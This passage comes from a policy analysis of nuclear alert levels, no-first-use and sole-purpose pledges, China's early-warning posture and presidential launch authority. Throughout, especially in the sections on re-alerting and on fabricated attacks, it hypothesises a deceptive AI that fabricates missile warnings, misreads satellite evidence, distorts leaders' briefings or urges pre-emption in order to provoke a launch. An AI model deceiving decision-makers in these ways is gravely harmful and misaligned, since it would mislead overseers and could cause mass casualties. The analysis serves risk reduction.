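The 2010 review did accept that presidents needed more time. It proposed investing in the command system and studying new ways to base land missiles that would reduce the pressure to launch promptly. In 2013 the administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, while keeping the ability to do it.

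The Trump administration's 2018 review rejected de-alerting on similar grounds. It warned that de-alerting would leave land-based missiles vulnerable and force the United States to rush them back to readiness in a crisis. The Biden administration's 2022 review also denied that the missiles were on hair-trigger alert, describing them as on day-to-day alert under several layers of control. It added that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand an initial attack. That claim weakens the 2018 warning, because a country that can withstand a first strike has less need to rush its missiles back to readiness.

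### If submarines guarantee retaliation

Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the "Re-Alerting Race"*, based his reply on the same point. He argued that submarines at sea deter an attack whether or not the silo missiles are ready, so the United States would gain nothing by re-alerting those missiles in a crisis. If it also gave up launch on warning, it would have no reason to race to re-alert them.

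In the game, secure submarines keep *R* near 90 whatever happens to the silos. A state that trusts its own submarines can also wait, because a first strike would not disarm it. Cartwright and Dvorkin similarly wrote that both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike and retaliate.

Wright's reply is persuasive about American silos, as long as the submarines stay hidden and can receive orders. An attack that killed the president and cut communications might delay retaliation from the sea. Alert silo missiles help with this problem only if the president orders a launch before the attack lands, which means risking a launch on a false warning. A more secure chain of command would also help, without requiring the president to decide so quickly.

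The reply is weaker for Russia, which has historically kept few submarines at sea and relied more on land-based missiles. Russian leaders might want to return those missiles to alert early in a crisis, even if the United States left its own off alert. American submarines would still deter a Russian attack, but Russia would have less reason to feel secure while it waited.

The case for de-alerting is weakest for states without secure submarines. India and Pakistan reportedly store at least some warheads separately from their missiles, and Pakistan has no ballistic-missile submarines. In a crisis, either country might want to assemble its weapons before an attack could destroy them, and the other might see this as preparation to strike. Permanent high alert would avoid this risk, but because missiles between neighbours arrive within minutes, it would leave almost no time to check a warning.

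Even for the United States, the argument assumes that leaders would follow the policy in a crisis. Wright shows that re-alerting the silo missiles would be unnecessary, but a president facing signs of war might still do it to appear resolute or to keep more options open.

### The American bar on lowering alert

Wright quotes General Eugene Habiger as saying that missiles and submarines would be off alert "within hours" of a presidential order. Congress has since made it harder to take the land-based missiles off alert. The latest annual defense act known to be in force is the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* lists it as Public Law 119-60.

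According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, Congress had set a minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles in every annual act since fiscal year 2017. Section 1632 of the new act puts that minimum into Title 10 of the US Code, along with a requirement to keep 450 launch facilities, so both will remain until Congress changes them.

The ban on lowering the missiles' alert level may not be permanent. The House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities* says the act prohibits the Pentagon from "reducing the responsiveness or alert status of the force". According to the committee, the original House provision barred the use of fiscal year 2026 funds to lower the alert level. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025) reports that the final act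 adopted that provision and added the permanent minimum. Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026) describes earlier bans on reducing readiness as limits on each year's funds, and mentions only missile and launch-facility numbers in the permanent rule.

The alert bar therefore probably applies only to money authorized for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. The Center's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) and *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) show that both chambers' committees included a bar in their bills for the following year, which suggests that Congress intends to keep renewing it.

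Such a ban would block the plan to turn the safety switches in the silos. It appears not to cover submarines or war plans, so a president might still be able to lower the submarines' readiness or remove launch-on-warning options. But if the silo missiles stayed ready, a later president could restore the launch-on-warning options without sending anyone to the silos.

### What re-alerting offers a deceptive AI

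De-alerted missiles might have to return to alert if a crisis became serious enough. A deceptive AI could provoke or misreport that return, which never happens with missiles that are always ready.

If false signs of war led a government to send crews to its silos to re-alert its missiles, the rival's satellites might detect the activity and its analysts would report it accurately. The rival might then re-alert too, which the first government would take as confirming the false signs. Better sensors would not necessarily stop this, because the activity would be real and the mistake would be about why each side was acting.

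An AI could also falsely report that a rival is re-alerting its missiles. Vehicles at a silo might be there for repairs, for an exercise or to return a missile to alert, and an analyst has to judge which. A false explanation of real vehicles may be easier to sustain than a fabricated missile attack. An AI that helps prepare briefings could also understate how long the rival needs to finish, or exaggerate delays on the leader's own side, making the race to re-alert look nearly lost.

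In the game above, a leader who expects little retaliation would rush on a modest suspicion of an attack, so the AI would not have to make one seem certain. A leader who expects heavy retaliation would rush only if almost sure. Secure retaliatory forces would therefore help against this kind of deception as well as against an actual attack.

Even so, high alert is not necessarily safer against an AI. If missiles were de-alerted, the AI would usually have to cause a re-alert before it could cause a launch, which would leave more time for someone to discover the deception. If the AI did cause a re-alert, the missiles would be about as ready as they are today, but the re-alert would have made the crisis worse.

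The added danger is greatest for states that would have to put their missiles back on alert to protect their ability to retaliate. It is much smaller for a state that relies on its submarines and leaves its silo missiles off alert throughout a crisis, because false signs of war would give it no reason to send crews to the silos.

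## The case for no first use, and its limit when an attack is fabricated

The re-alerting race depends on each state's fear that the other will strike first. A no-first-use pledge is meant to reduce that fear, but on its own it changes nothing about the missiles. China and India are the only nuclear-armed states that now formally maintain such a pledge. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

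### What advocates expect from a pledge

Advocates of no first use mainly want to prevent pre-emption, a first strike by a state that thinks its rival is about to attack. Tannenwald (2019) argues in *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* that the large and accurate American arsenal, missile defences and precise conventional weapons may together persuade Russian or Chinese leaders that the United States could disarm them in a single strike, which would give them a reason to fire first in a crisis. A convincing American pledge would weaken that reason and rule out an option that a frightened president might otherwise choose.

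The game in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much a no-first-use pledge could achieve. A state that would lose 20 by striking first should do so once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will strike. If it puts that chance at 40%, and the rival's pledge persuades it to lower its estimate to 20%, it does better to wait. But a state that expects very little retaliation, and would lose only 5 by striking first, has a threshold of about 10%, so the same pledge would not be enough. A pledge therefore works best between states that could each retaliate.

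A state that keeps the pledge also gives up any chance of launching a nuclear strike before its rival does. Tannenwald thinks this is no loss, because she sees no situation that using nuclear weapons first would improve.

A state that never intends to strike first can also manage with a smaller and less threatening force. In *Nuclear weapons dangers and policy options*, Fetter, Garwin and von Hippel (2018) blame counterforce targeting for the size of the American and Russian arsenals and for each side's reluctance to make unilateral cuts. The declared aim of such targeting is to limit the damage an enemy could do, but they think an attack on those targets would more probably trigger massive retaliation, because many of the targeted missiles are ready to launch on warning.

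Tannenwald gives an early example of the same reasoning inside the Pentagon. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan their forces on the assumption that "we will not strike first with such weapons". He did so partly to resist the Air Force's demand for a first-strike capability and the enormous purchases it would have required.

Some critics object that a force designed only for retaliation would have to threaten cities. Tannenwald concedes the point but replies that attacks on military targets would also kill huge numbers of civilians. Fetter and colleagues cite a 2001 estimate that the direct effects of an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 8 to 15 million people. A more influential objection in Washington is that the threat of first use protects allies from conventional attack. This objection was a major reason the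 Obama administration did not adopt a no-first-use pledge in 2016.

### Why the pledge doesn't apply to a fabricated attack

All these arguments concern a leader who is thinking about starting a nuclear war. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are already on their way would see firing back as retaliation, which every no-first-use pledge permits, so an adviser who wants to stop the launch can't appeal to the pledge. If the leader launches and the missiles don't exist, the country will have used nuclear weapons first, even though everyone involved believed they were keeping the pledge.

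A no-first-use pledge refers to what the other side has done, but a leader can only act on what he or she believes it has done. Stricter wording, under which only a confirmed nuclear explosion counts as "use", could help. It would also commit the country to riding out an attack before retaliating, which is a more demanding reform than no first use.

Four cases show where the ordinary pledge makes a difference.

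The pledge doesn't restrain a leader at all when the deception is a fabricated report of incoming missiles, for the reason just given. This deception also leaves people the least time to think.

An AI could produce false strategic warning by fabricating signs that an attack is coming. The leader would still know that no one had used a nuclear weapon, so striking would break a no-first-use pledge, and the officers carrying out the order would know that too. If the military has planned only for retaliation, it may not have a pre-emptive option ready.

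But a no-first-use pledge is hardest to keep when the threat looks greatest. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, thinks China's leaders would probably consider abandoning theirs if they faced an existential threat, and cites a 2004 Chinese military text that suggests the same. An AI fabricating signs of an attack would presumably try to make the threat look existential.

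The pledge also doesn't stop a leader from preparing to fight. A government could respond to false signs of a coming attack by arming and dispersing its missiles without launching any. If a false report of incoming missiles followed, the weapons would be ready and the pledge would no longer apply. The first deception would therefore make the second more dangerous, even though the pledge had prevented an immediate strike.

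**AI could give bad advice to pre-empt in a genuine crisis.** *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies and war games found language models could contribute to escalation or nuclear use. Some Chinese researchers worry that commanders would trust automated assessments too much in a crisis, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *Страх в Китай* ("Fear in China", 2026).

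A no-first-use pledge is probably most useful against bad advice to strike first, because it gives the leader a reason to reject the advice without finding the error in it. Suppose an AI calculates that a first strike would destroy 90% of the rival's missiles. The figure may be wrong, but a leader who has ruled out striking first doesn't need to check it. To get around the pledge, the AI would have to fabricate an attack by claiming that the rival had already fired.

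**A fabricated nuclear detonation.** A leader who believes that a nuclear weapon has exploded on the country's territory would think any no-first-use pledge permits retaliation. Even a leader who had promised to ride out an attack would seem to have confirmation of one. This deception should be harder to maintain, because the supposed target is still standing and people can try to contact it. A real nuclear explosion blamed on the wrong country would be harder to disprove. The pledge would forbid a nuclear strike on that country, but the leader wouldn't know this.

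The pledge therefore restrains a leader only in the second and third cases. Those deceptions may be easier to carry out, since neither has to fool the missile sensors. So a pledge is worth having against an AI, but a government that relied on it alone would have no protection from a convincing false alarm.

### Declared and enforced pledges

A state can declare a no-first-use pledge in words alone, or enforce it by also arranging its nuclear forces so that the pledge is difficult to break. Tannenwald thinks a credible American pledge would require changes to targeting, alert levels, launch on warning and the weapons the country buys. A state can go further by storing its warheads apart from its missiles.

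These measures work differently against the four deceptions.

| Deception | Pledge in words only | Pledge, with no plan to launch on warning | Pledge, with warheads stored apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated incoming missiles | No restraint | Forces expect to wait for an explosion, though a leader might improvise | Launch delayed by hours or more |
| Fabricated signs of a coming attack | Forbids a strike, but not preparations for one | The same, with less pressure to prepare | Launch delayed, unless the leader has already ordered the warheads out |
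| AI advice to pre-empt | Forbids a strike | Forbids a strike | Forbids a strike and delays one |
| Fabricated detonation | No restraint | No restraint | Launch delayed by hours or more |

Storing warheads helps in the first and last cases because, like other physical forms of de-alerting, it delays a launch whatever the leader believes. A state can do this with or without a no-first-use pledge.

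The usual objection to a no-first-use pledge is that no one can verify it. Sceptics call it "cheap talk" because a government can make the promise without giving anything up and break it without warning. Defense One's *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling* (2021) argues that rhetoric alone won't fundamentally change how an adversary behaves. Advocates such as Tannenwald reply that a state can show it means the promise by building forces suited only to retaliation.

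In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) tested whether rivals believed the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. They used the theory of costly signals, which holds that a promise is convincing when it would be too damaging for an insincere government to make. They found that rivals believed a pledge only if relations were already fairly good, or if the pledging state's military was unable to use nuclear weapons first against them. According to a University of Oslo summary of a talk on the research, these conditions don't depend on whether a formal pledge exists.

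This is strong evidence that words will not calm a frightened rival. It only partly supports the advocates' reply, because being unable to strike first is a much stricter condition than keeping warheads in a depot. It also means that a rival's pledge would do little to help a leader facing a false alarm. A leader who trusted the pledge would have good reason to doubt the warning, but that trust would probably be missing in a serious crisis between hostile states.

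But a pledge can restrain the state that makes it even if no rival believes it. When an AI recommends a first strike, the pledge's effect depends on whether the leader and the officers feel bound by it. Talmadge and colleagues studied what adversaries thought, so their findings don't settle that.

The Soviet pledge shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether a no-first-use pledge is real. NATO leaders doubted that it had any substance, though Tannenwald mentions some evidence that it was real and affected Soviet war planning. NATO would not have seen a change in secret war plans. Russia gave up the pledge as its conventional forces deteriorated, after the United States had declined to make one in return.

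India pledged no first use after its 1998 nuclear tests. The pledge is partly built into its forces, because India keeps its warheads and missiles apart. India also has a much larger conventional military than Pakistan, so it has less need to threaten first use. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to offset that advantage and has refused to make the same promise. Tannenwald quotes analysts who consider India's policy "neither a stable nor a reliable predictor" of what its leaders would do. In 2019 India's defence minister said the policy might change with circumstances, though an Indian official reaffirmed it in September 2025.

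### China's pledge and its move toward early-warning launch

China has made the same promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Cheng quotes, repeats that China will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". A Defence Ministry spokesperson restated the policy in June 2026 (Mahmud, 2026, *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*).

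For decades, China's nuclear forces matched its no-first-use pledge unusually well. In 2019, Tannenwald called China the best example of such a pledge put into practice, because it stored its warheads separately from its missiles and did not keep the missiles ready to launch on warning. Even if a fabricated missile attack had completely convinced China's leaders, they might have had little to launch before the supposed warheads were due.

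Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads, nearly all of them still stored apart from their launchers. They add that President Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. However, some land-based missiles may receive warheads during exercises, and US officials have said privately that submarines on patrol carry them. Partly on that basis, Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026.

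Meanwhile, China is building the capability to launch much faster. The U.S. Department of Defense's latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), concludes that China probably made progress in 2024 toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which the report describes as similar to launch on warning.

According to the Pentagon, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably then confirm the report. If the missile took 30 minutes to arrive, China's leaders and crews would have about 26 minutes left to confirm the attack, decide and launch, or about 11 minutes if a submarine-launched missile arrived in 15.

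The Pentagon also reports that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024, as such a counterstrike would require. It thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, very probably for this purpose. Mahmud cites a higher figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, of hundreds of missiles loaded into China's three new silo fields.

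A missile in a silo can't take part in a nuclear counterstrike without its warhead, and the location of the warheads is the hardest thing for outsiders to determine. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. They think China may have produced many of these for missiles it is still deploying. China may therefore have the sensors and the missiles in silos needed for early-warning launch while still keeping the warheads elsewhere.

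This uncertainty also limits the argument that force posture makes a pledge visible. Other countries can photograph silo fields and radars by satellite and observe test launches, but they can't tell from these whether a particular missile carries a warhead. The same photographs might be consistent with China having kept its old posture or having largely abandoned it.

Analysts draw different conclusions about China's intentions from these changes. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2021 that he could "[drive] a truck through" the no-first-use policy. Cheng found that China still appears to follow the policy in doctrine and operations, though it is likely adopting early-warning counterstrike. Zhang (2026) also sees continuity, arguing from Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size and shape of the force have always followed the leadership's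 view of who its main adversary is.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, a fabricated attack could lead China to launch without breaking its 1964 pledge. Launching on early warning is consistent with no first use, because China would be responding to missiles it believed an enemy had fired. But it would remove the delay that used to protect Chinese leaders from acting on a false report. Against a deceptive AI, losing that delay would matter more than a change in the pledge's wording.

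AI may be one of the pressures pushing China in this direction. A New York Times report, summarised by Actualno, draws on more than 100 Chinese studies and describes a concern that American AI could make Chinese missiles easier to find and destroy. Su and colleagues warn that such fears may lead a state to adopt launch on warning to preserve its deterrent. The state would then rely more on its warning system just as AI made that system harder to trust.

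Much depends on how China checks a warning before acting on it, and Cheng finds it unclear how much verification or delegation the new posture will involve. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* suggests that the emphasis on speed may weaken safeguards. It cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives (real attacks that a system misses), an emphasis American military analysts did not share. It also reports that a Rocket Force research director was praised for removing security measures that slowed command procedures. Chinese researchers do recognise the danger of false alarms, and technical papers can't show how the leadership would behave. Still, a system tuned to avoid missing real attacks will usually produce more false alarms, and its operators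 may be readier to believe a fabricated attack.

China has also proposed that other countries make the pledge, in a 1994 draft treaty and a 2024 initiative. Alberque (2025) objects that the proposal covers only the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves out India and Pakistan.

According to the Pentagon, Beijing cites its no-first-use pledge, along with US policy on Taiwan, as a reason for refusing substantive talks on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. The pledge would not prevent an accidental war that began with a false report of incoming missiles.

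## The United States dispute over no first use and sole purpose, 2016 to 2022

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Barack Obama considered making that promise in 2016, and Joe Biden became president in 2021 hoping to make a similar one. Neither president made such a promise, largely because allies and senior officials objected.

### What the competing formulas permit

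A no-first-use pledge limits what a president may do, while a sole-purpose declaration describes what the weapons are for, and its effect depends on the wording. As vice president, Biden said in The White House's *Remarks by the Vice President on Nuclear Security* (2017) that the arsenal's sole purpose should be deterring a nuclear attack and, "if necessary, retaliating against" one.

Both presidents kept a policy with weaker wording. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) states that "the fundamental role of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack". The word "fundamental" leaves room for other roles, and the Pentagon reserves nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" that may include a non-nuclear attack. The Pentagon also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

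Fetter and Wolfsthal (2018), in *No First Use and Credible Deterrence*, write that most analysts treat sole purpose as equivalent to no first use. Both had worked on security policy in the Obama White House, and they reason that a country whose weapons serve only to deter nuclear use has no reason to fire them first. Their reasoning is convincing when the threat is a conventional invasion, but less so for a pre-emptive strike. A president who thought a rival was about to launch might claim that destroying its missiles was a defence against nuclear attack, and so within the sole purpose. Biden's word "retaliating" makes that claim harder to defend, though Mount (2022), in *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review*, noted that Biden had never clearly defined the policy.

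| Situation | No first use | Sole purpose, in Biden's wording | Fundamental role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, chemical, biological or cyber attack | Forbids a nuclear response | Forbids a nuclear response | Permits one in extreme circumstances |
| A nuclear rival seems about to attack | Forbids a strike | Seems to forbid a strike | Permits one in extreme circumstances |
| Sensors report incoming nuclear missiles | Permits launch | Permits launch | Permits launch |
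| A nuclear weapon has exploded | Permits retaliation | Permits retaliation | Permits retaliation |

### Obama's review in 2016

Obama's officials had already considered sole purpose for the 2010 posture review. They decided that the United States might still need nuclear weapons against some conventional or biological attacks, and promised to work towards conditions in which it would not need them for that purpose. In June 2016 Benjamin Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, said the administration was looking for further ways to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and "the risk of inadvertent use" (Reif and Kimball 2016).

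The National Security Council discussed a no-first-use pledge that July. Sonne, Lubold and Lee reported in the Wall Street Journal that Secretary of State John Kerry, Defense Secretary Ash Carter and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz opposed it. Kerry cited allies' worries. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea had expressed reservations, and Germany had raised concerns. Carter argued that allies who doubted American protection might start their own nuclear programmes. According to E-International Relations, Admiral Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, thought a pledge could undermine deterrence and stability.

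William Perry, a former defence secretary, supported the pledge and said "It's the right time". But by September Obama seemed to have sided with his serving advisers, according to a New York Times report quoted in Hot Air's *Obama unlikely to vow no first use of nuclear weapons* (2016). They had warned him that a pledge would unsettle Japan and South Korea, where Donald Trump's campaign remarks had already raised fears of an American withdrawal from Asia. Carter and Kerry also thought recent Russian and Chinese moves made it the wrong time for a pledge.

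Biden gave his sole-purpose speech in January 2017, nine days before the Obama administration left office. He said it was "hard to envision a plausible scenario" in which American first use would be necessary or make sense. He was speaking for Obama too, but the speech did not change the policy.

### The 2018 review and attacks on the warning system

The Trump administration's 2018 review gave examples of non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response. They included attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2022) quoted the passage.

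Fetter and Wolfsthal thought the review widened the circumstances in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons first. They also found it odd that the administration warned adversaries that limited nuclear first use could bring "no possible benefits" while keeping the option for itself. Richard Johnson, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2022 review, said at an Atlantic Council event that year that he understood the earlier review's examples were partly meant to narrow the policy by explaining it. But some people had taken them as lowering the bar for nuclear use, he said, so his team left them out. When the moderator, David Sanger of the New York Times, asked whether the examples still applied, Johnson would say only that leaving them out was "a conscious decision".

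Suppose a deceptive AI broke into the American warning network and left false evidence pointing to Russia or China. Under the 2018 wording, which gives an attack on warning systems as an example, an adviser could cite the intrusion as possible grounds for a nuclear response before anyone had reported a missile. A president would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over an intrusion alone, but might see it as the opening of a larger attack. A no-first-use or sole-purpose policy would rule out a nuclear response until there was a report of a nuclear attack. The 2022 wording leaves unclear whether an attack on warning systems could justify a nuclear response.

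### The bills in Congress

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill that would bar a president from ordering the first use of nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. They first introduced it in 2016, while Obama was president, and meant it to apply to every president, according to the Council for a Livable World (2017).

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith proposed a simpler bill in 2019. It would set a US policy of not using nuclear weapons first, even after a declaration of war.

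The Markey–Lieu bill might restrict launch on warning as well as first use. Markey and six other senators, including Warren, introduced the latest Senate version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, in January 2025. LegiList, a site that tracks legislation, summarises the bill as defining a first-use strike as one made "without confirming that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies.

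If "strike" means an explosion, a president could not launch on warning without a vote in Congress, and there would be no time to hold one. The law would then require the president to ride out an attack before retaliating, which is not required by no first use or sole purpose. If a missile in flight counts as a strike, the president could launch once the warning system had confirmed it. A fabricated attack would meet that test if it fooled the people confirming it.

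### Biden's campaign promise and the 2022 review

Biden repeated his sole-purpose formula in a 2020 campaign article in *Foreign Affairs*. He promised to put it into practice "in consultation with the U.S. military and U.S. allies", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals at Time of Heightened Nuclear Danger*. Johnson later stressed that condition when explaining why the promise had not become policy.

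After Biden took office, his officials spent many months hearing from allies in Europe and Asia, a process Johnson called "nuclear speed dating". Alexandra Bell of the State Department said allies held a range of positions, which officials chose not to attribute to particular countries. She understood from the talks that allies wanted to continue "strategic ambiguity", in which the United States does not say exactly when it would use nuclear weapons. Sanger said he had heard from "extremely unhappy allies" who feared that Biden would adopt sole purpose.

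The outcome was clear by March 2022, when the Pentagon issued a one-page summary with the "fundamental role" wording, as ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2022) reported. In the full review that October, the US Department of Defense concluded that no first use and sole purpose would both bring "an unacceptable level of risk", because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage and some allies were especially vulnerable to them. The department kept sole purpose as a goal and promised to look for steps towards it with allies.

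Officials could confuse these policies too. At the Atlantic Council event, Cindy Lersten, of the agency that maintains American warheads, said the United States had a no-first-use policy, and Johnson immediately corrected her.

### Whether the threat of first use protects allies

Allies near a stronger or nuclear-armed neighbour fear that an American no-first-use pledge would make a conventional war more likely. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, reportedly raised this objection in 2016 about North Korea and China. Brookings' *Before moving to no first use, think about Northeast Asia* similarly argues that South Korea and Japan, which North Korea regularly threatens with missile attack, would imagine the worst at any sign that the American guarantee was weakening. Klingner (2016), in *US ‘No First Use’ Pledge Would Degrade Allied Defense*, argues that the guarantee also protects allies from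 coercion and limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Keith Payne, president of the National Institute for Public Policy, told the Journal that a pledge would weaken deterrence of chemical, biological and advanced conventional attacks for "no obvious benefit".

Fetter and Wolfsthal reply that these objections confuse two kinds of protection. Under a no-first-use pledge, the United States can still threaten to retaliate if someone uses nuclear weapons against Japan. It gives up only the threat to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, a threat they consider hard to believe. They test that threat against the wars Japan is most likely to face.

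- If North Korea fired conventional missiles at Japanese bases, the United States could destroy the launch sites without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would make sense only if it was certain to destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons, since any survivors might hit Tokyo.
- In a clash with China over the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, a nuclear strike would be wildly disproportionate.
- If China attacked American bases in Japan during a war over Taiwan, a nuclear strike on Chinese missile bases might look like an attempt to disarm China. China might then retaliate against Japan.

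Fetter and Wolfsthal conclude that a threat neither ally would want to carry out can't deter much. It can also become what the political scientist Scott Sagan calls a "commitment trap", in which a president carries out an unwise threat to avoid being exposed as a bluffer. Efforts to make the threat believable may add to the danger. During the Cold War, NATO backed its threat of first use by placing thousands of nuclear weapons close to the border with the Soviet bloc, where an invading army could have overrun them within hours. Commanders would have had to use them quickly or lose them.

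The scenarios make a persuasive case that first use would be unwise, but they don't show that threatening it is useless. Even a small chance of a nuclear response may deter an adversary, and the Pentagon says its policy is meant to complicate an adversary's calculations. Fetter and Wolfsthal also rely on American conventional superiority, which they illustrate with military spending figures from 2017. By 2022 the Pentagon was less confident that non-nuclear means were enough.

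If allies acquired their own nuclear weapons, as Carter warned they might, the risk of a mistaken launch could also rise. A nuclear-armed Japan or South Korea would have only minutes to judge a warning of missiles from a neighbour, and each would have its own warning system that an AI could deceive. But this risk arises only if a pledge would drive them to build weapons, and Fetter and Wolfsthal think allies could come to accept one after serious talks and stronger conventional defences.

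### What the participants said about mistaken launch

Officials who argued over first use focused mainly on a president who chooses to start a nuclear war. In the Journal's account of the July 2016 meeting, the objections concern allies, Russia and North Korea, and nobody mentions a false warning. Rhodes had named inadvertent use as a reason for the review, but the participants seem to have spent little time on it.

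Fetter and Wolfsthal list fewer accidents and miscalculations among the benefits of a pledge, but they are mostly concerned about threats that could escalate, such as Trump's towards North Korea in 2017. They would allow nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear attack. They do not discuss whether the United States could retaliate when sensors have reported an attack that has not yet landed.

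In his 2017 speech, Biden said the Pentagon had changed its planning to rely less on launch under attack and to give the president more flexibility, then made the case for sole purpose without connecting the two. The 2022 review also treated them separately. The Pentagon rejected no first use and sole purpose because of non-nuclear threats to allies. Several pages later, it defended the existing alert posture, arguing that reliable sensors and careful procedures would give the president enough time and that "in the most plausible scenarios" there would be time for full deliberation. That is less reassuring if an agent is trying to cause a launch, because it could fabricate whichever attack left the least time.

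Even if Obama had pledged no first use, or Biden had adopted sole purpose, a president could still have launched on a false report of incoming missiles, since the launch would have counted as retaliation. James Cartwright and Bruce Blair called for no first use in 2016, and both also campaigned to take missiles off high alert. But the proposals Obama and Biden considered concerned declared policy on first use, and adopting them would not have required changing the missiles' readiness.

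The change would still have removed the option of a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Reif and Kimball point out that American policy allows nuclear first use to pre-empt "a real or suspected nuclear attack", and false signs that an attack is being prepared might provoke such a strike.

### American policy in late 2026

No later posture review appears to be public as of October 2026, so the 2022 review is the latest full statement of American policy on first use. It doesn't bind President Trump, who can change declared policy without Congress. As a candidate in 2016, he refused to rule out first use.

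The Markey–Lieu bill has not advanced. In late May 2026, sixteen months after Lieu introduced the House version, the legislation tracker WTFVote still listed it as in committee. Markey also drafted the bill's restriction as a Senate amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026.

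## The case for changing who decides and when, with the missiles left ready

Some reformers would leave the missiles on alert and change the procedure for deciding to fire them. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, Brown and Lewis argue for this approach, which they call putting "time on the clock" instead of "lengthening the fuse". They warn that slowing the missiles without changing the war plans could increase the pressure on a president, who would still expect to respond promptly and might rush to put the missiles back on alert.

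One proposal is to issue new employment guidance, the document in which a president tells the Pentagon what nuclear forces must be able to do and from which planners write the strike options. The new guidance would drop the requirement for a prompt response. Planners would instead write options that assume the forces wait for days or longer before retaliating, and the military would practice them in exercises. Some forces would stay on alert, but their stated purpose would be to give the president time to confirm an attack, its size and its origin.

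Leaving the missiles ready also avoids a mechanical problem. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official interviewed for *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), said that the Minuteman guidance system was built to run continuously and fairly often fails to restart after maintenance. He doubts that anyone knows how many de-alerted missiles would come back into service.

### Where a single failure is enough

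The American launch procedure depends on one person, one briefing and one set of communication links. A failure in any of them could cause a mistaken launch or prevent a justified one.

The president alone can order nuclear use and doesn't have to consult anyone. Knight-Boyle traces this authority mainly to policy tradition, beginning with a 1948 National Security Council decision. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but underground launch crews can't know why an order was given. A few refusals might not prevent a launch either, since two of the five crews in a squadron can launch its 50 missiles.

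*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that in some exercises the president's briefing on an attack lasts as little as 30 seconds, followed by six minutes or less to decide. It also reports that in exercises and real incidents advisers often failed to join the call in time, and sometimes none did, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. An AI that distorted this briefing would have to mislead very few people.

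AI might also help prepare the briefing. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, suggests an advanced model could combine intelligence faster than people can and recommend strike options. That could save minutes, but even more of what the president knows would come through one system.

Communication links carry the warning to the president and the order to the crews. They have backups, including airborne command posts, but in *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) expected the network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, while submarines could last for months. If the links fail, nobody can order a launch or cancel one.

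### Ending launch on warning

As Wright points out, the United States keeps the option to launch on warning, but nothing requires a president to use it. A president could remove that option without a new law by adopting a ride-out policy. In the guidance for that policy, the president would tell planners to delete the options that depend on firing before enemy warheads land.

Blair would also end the training and exercises for launch on warning. When a warning came, the president, successors and senior advisers would use the available minutes to evacuate, and the command system would gather information about the attack instead of preparing a quick launch. He thinks this would also improve the response to a real attack. A retired general told him that Jimmy Carter, in an exercise, reacted angrily to a simulated limited Soviet strike by ordering a massive one.

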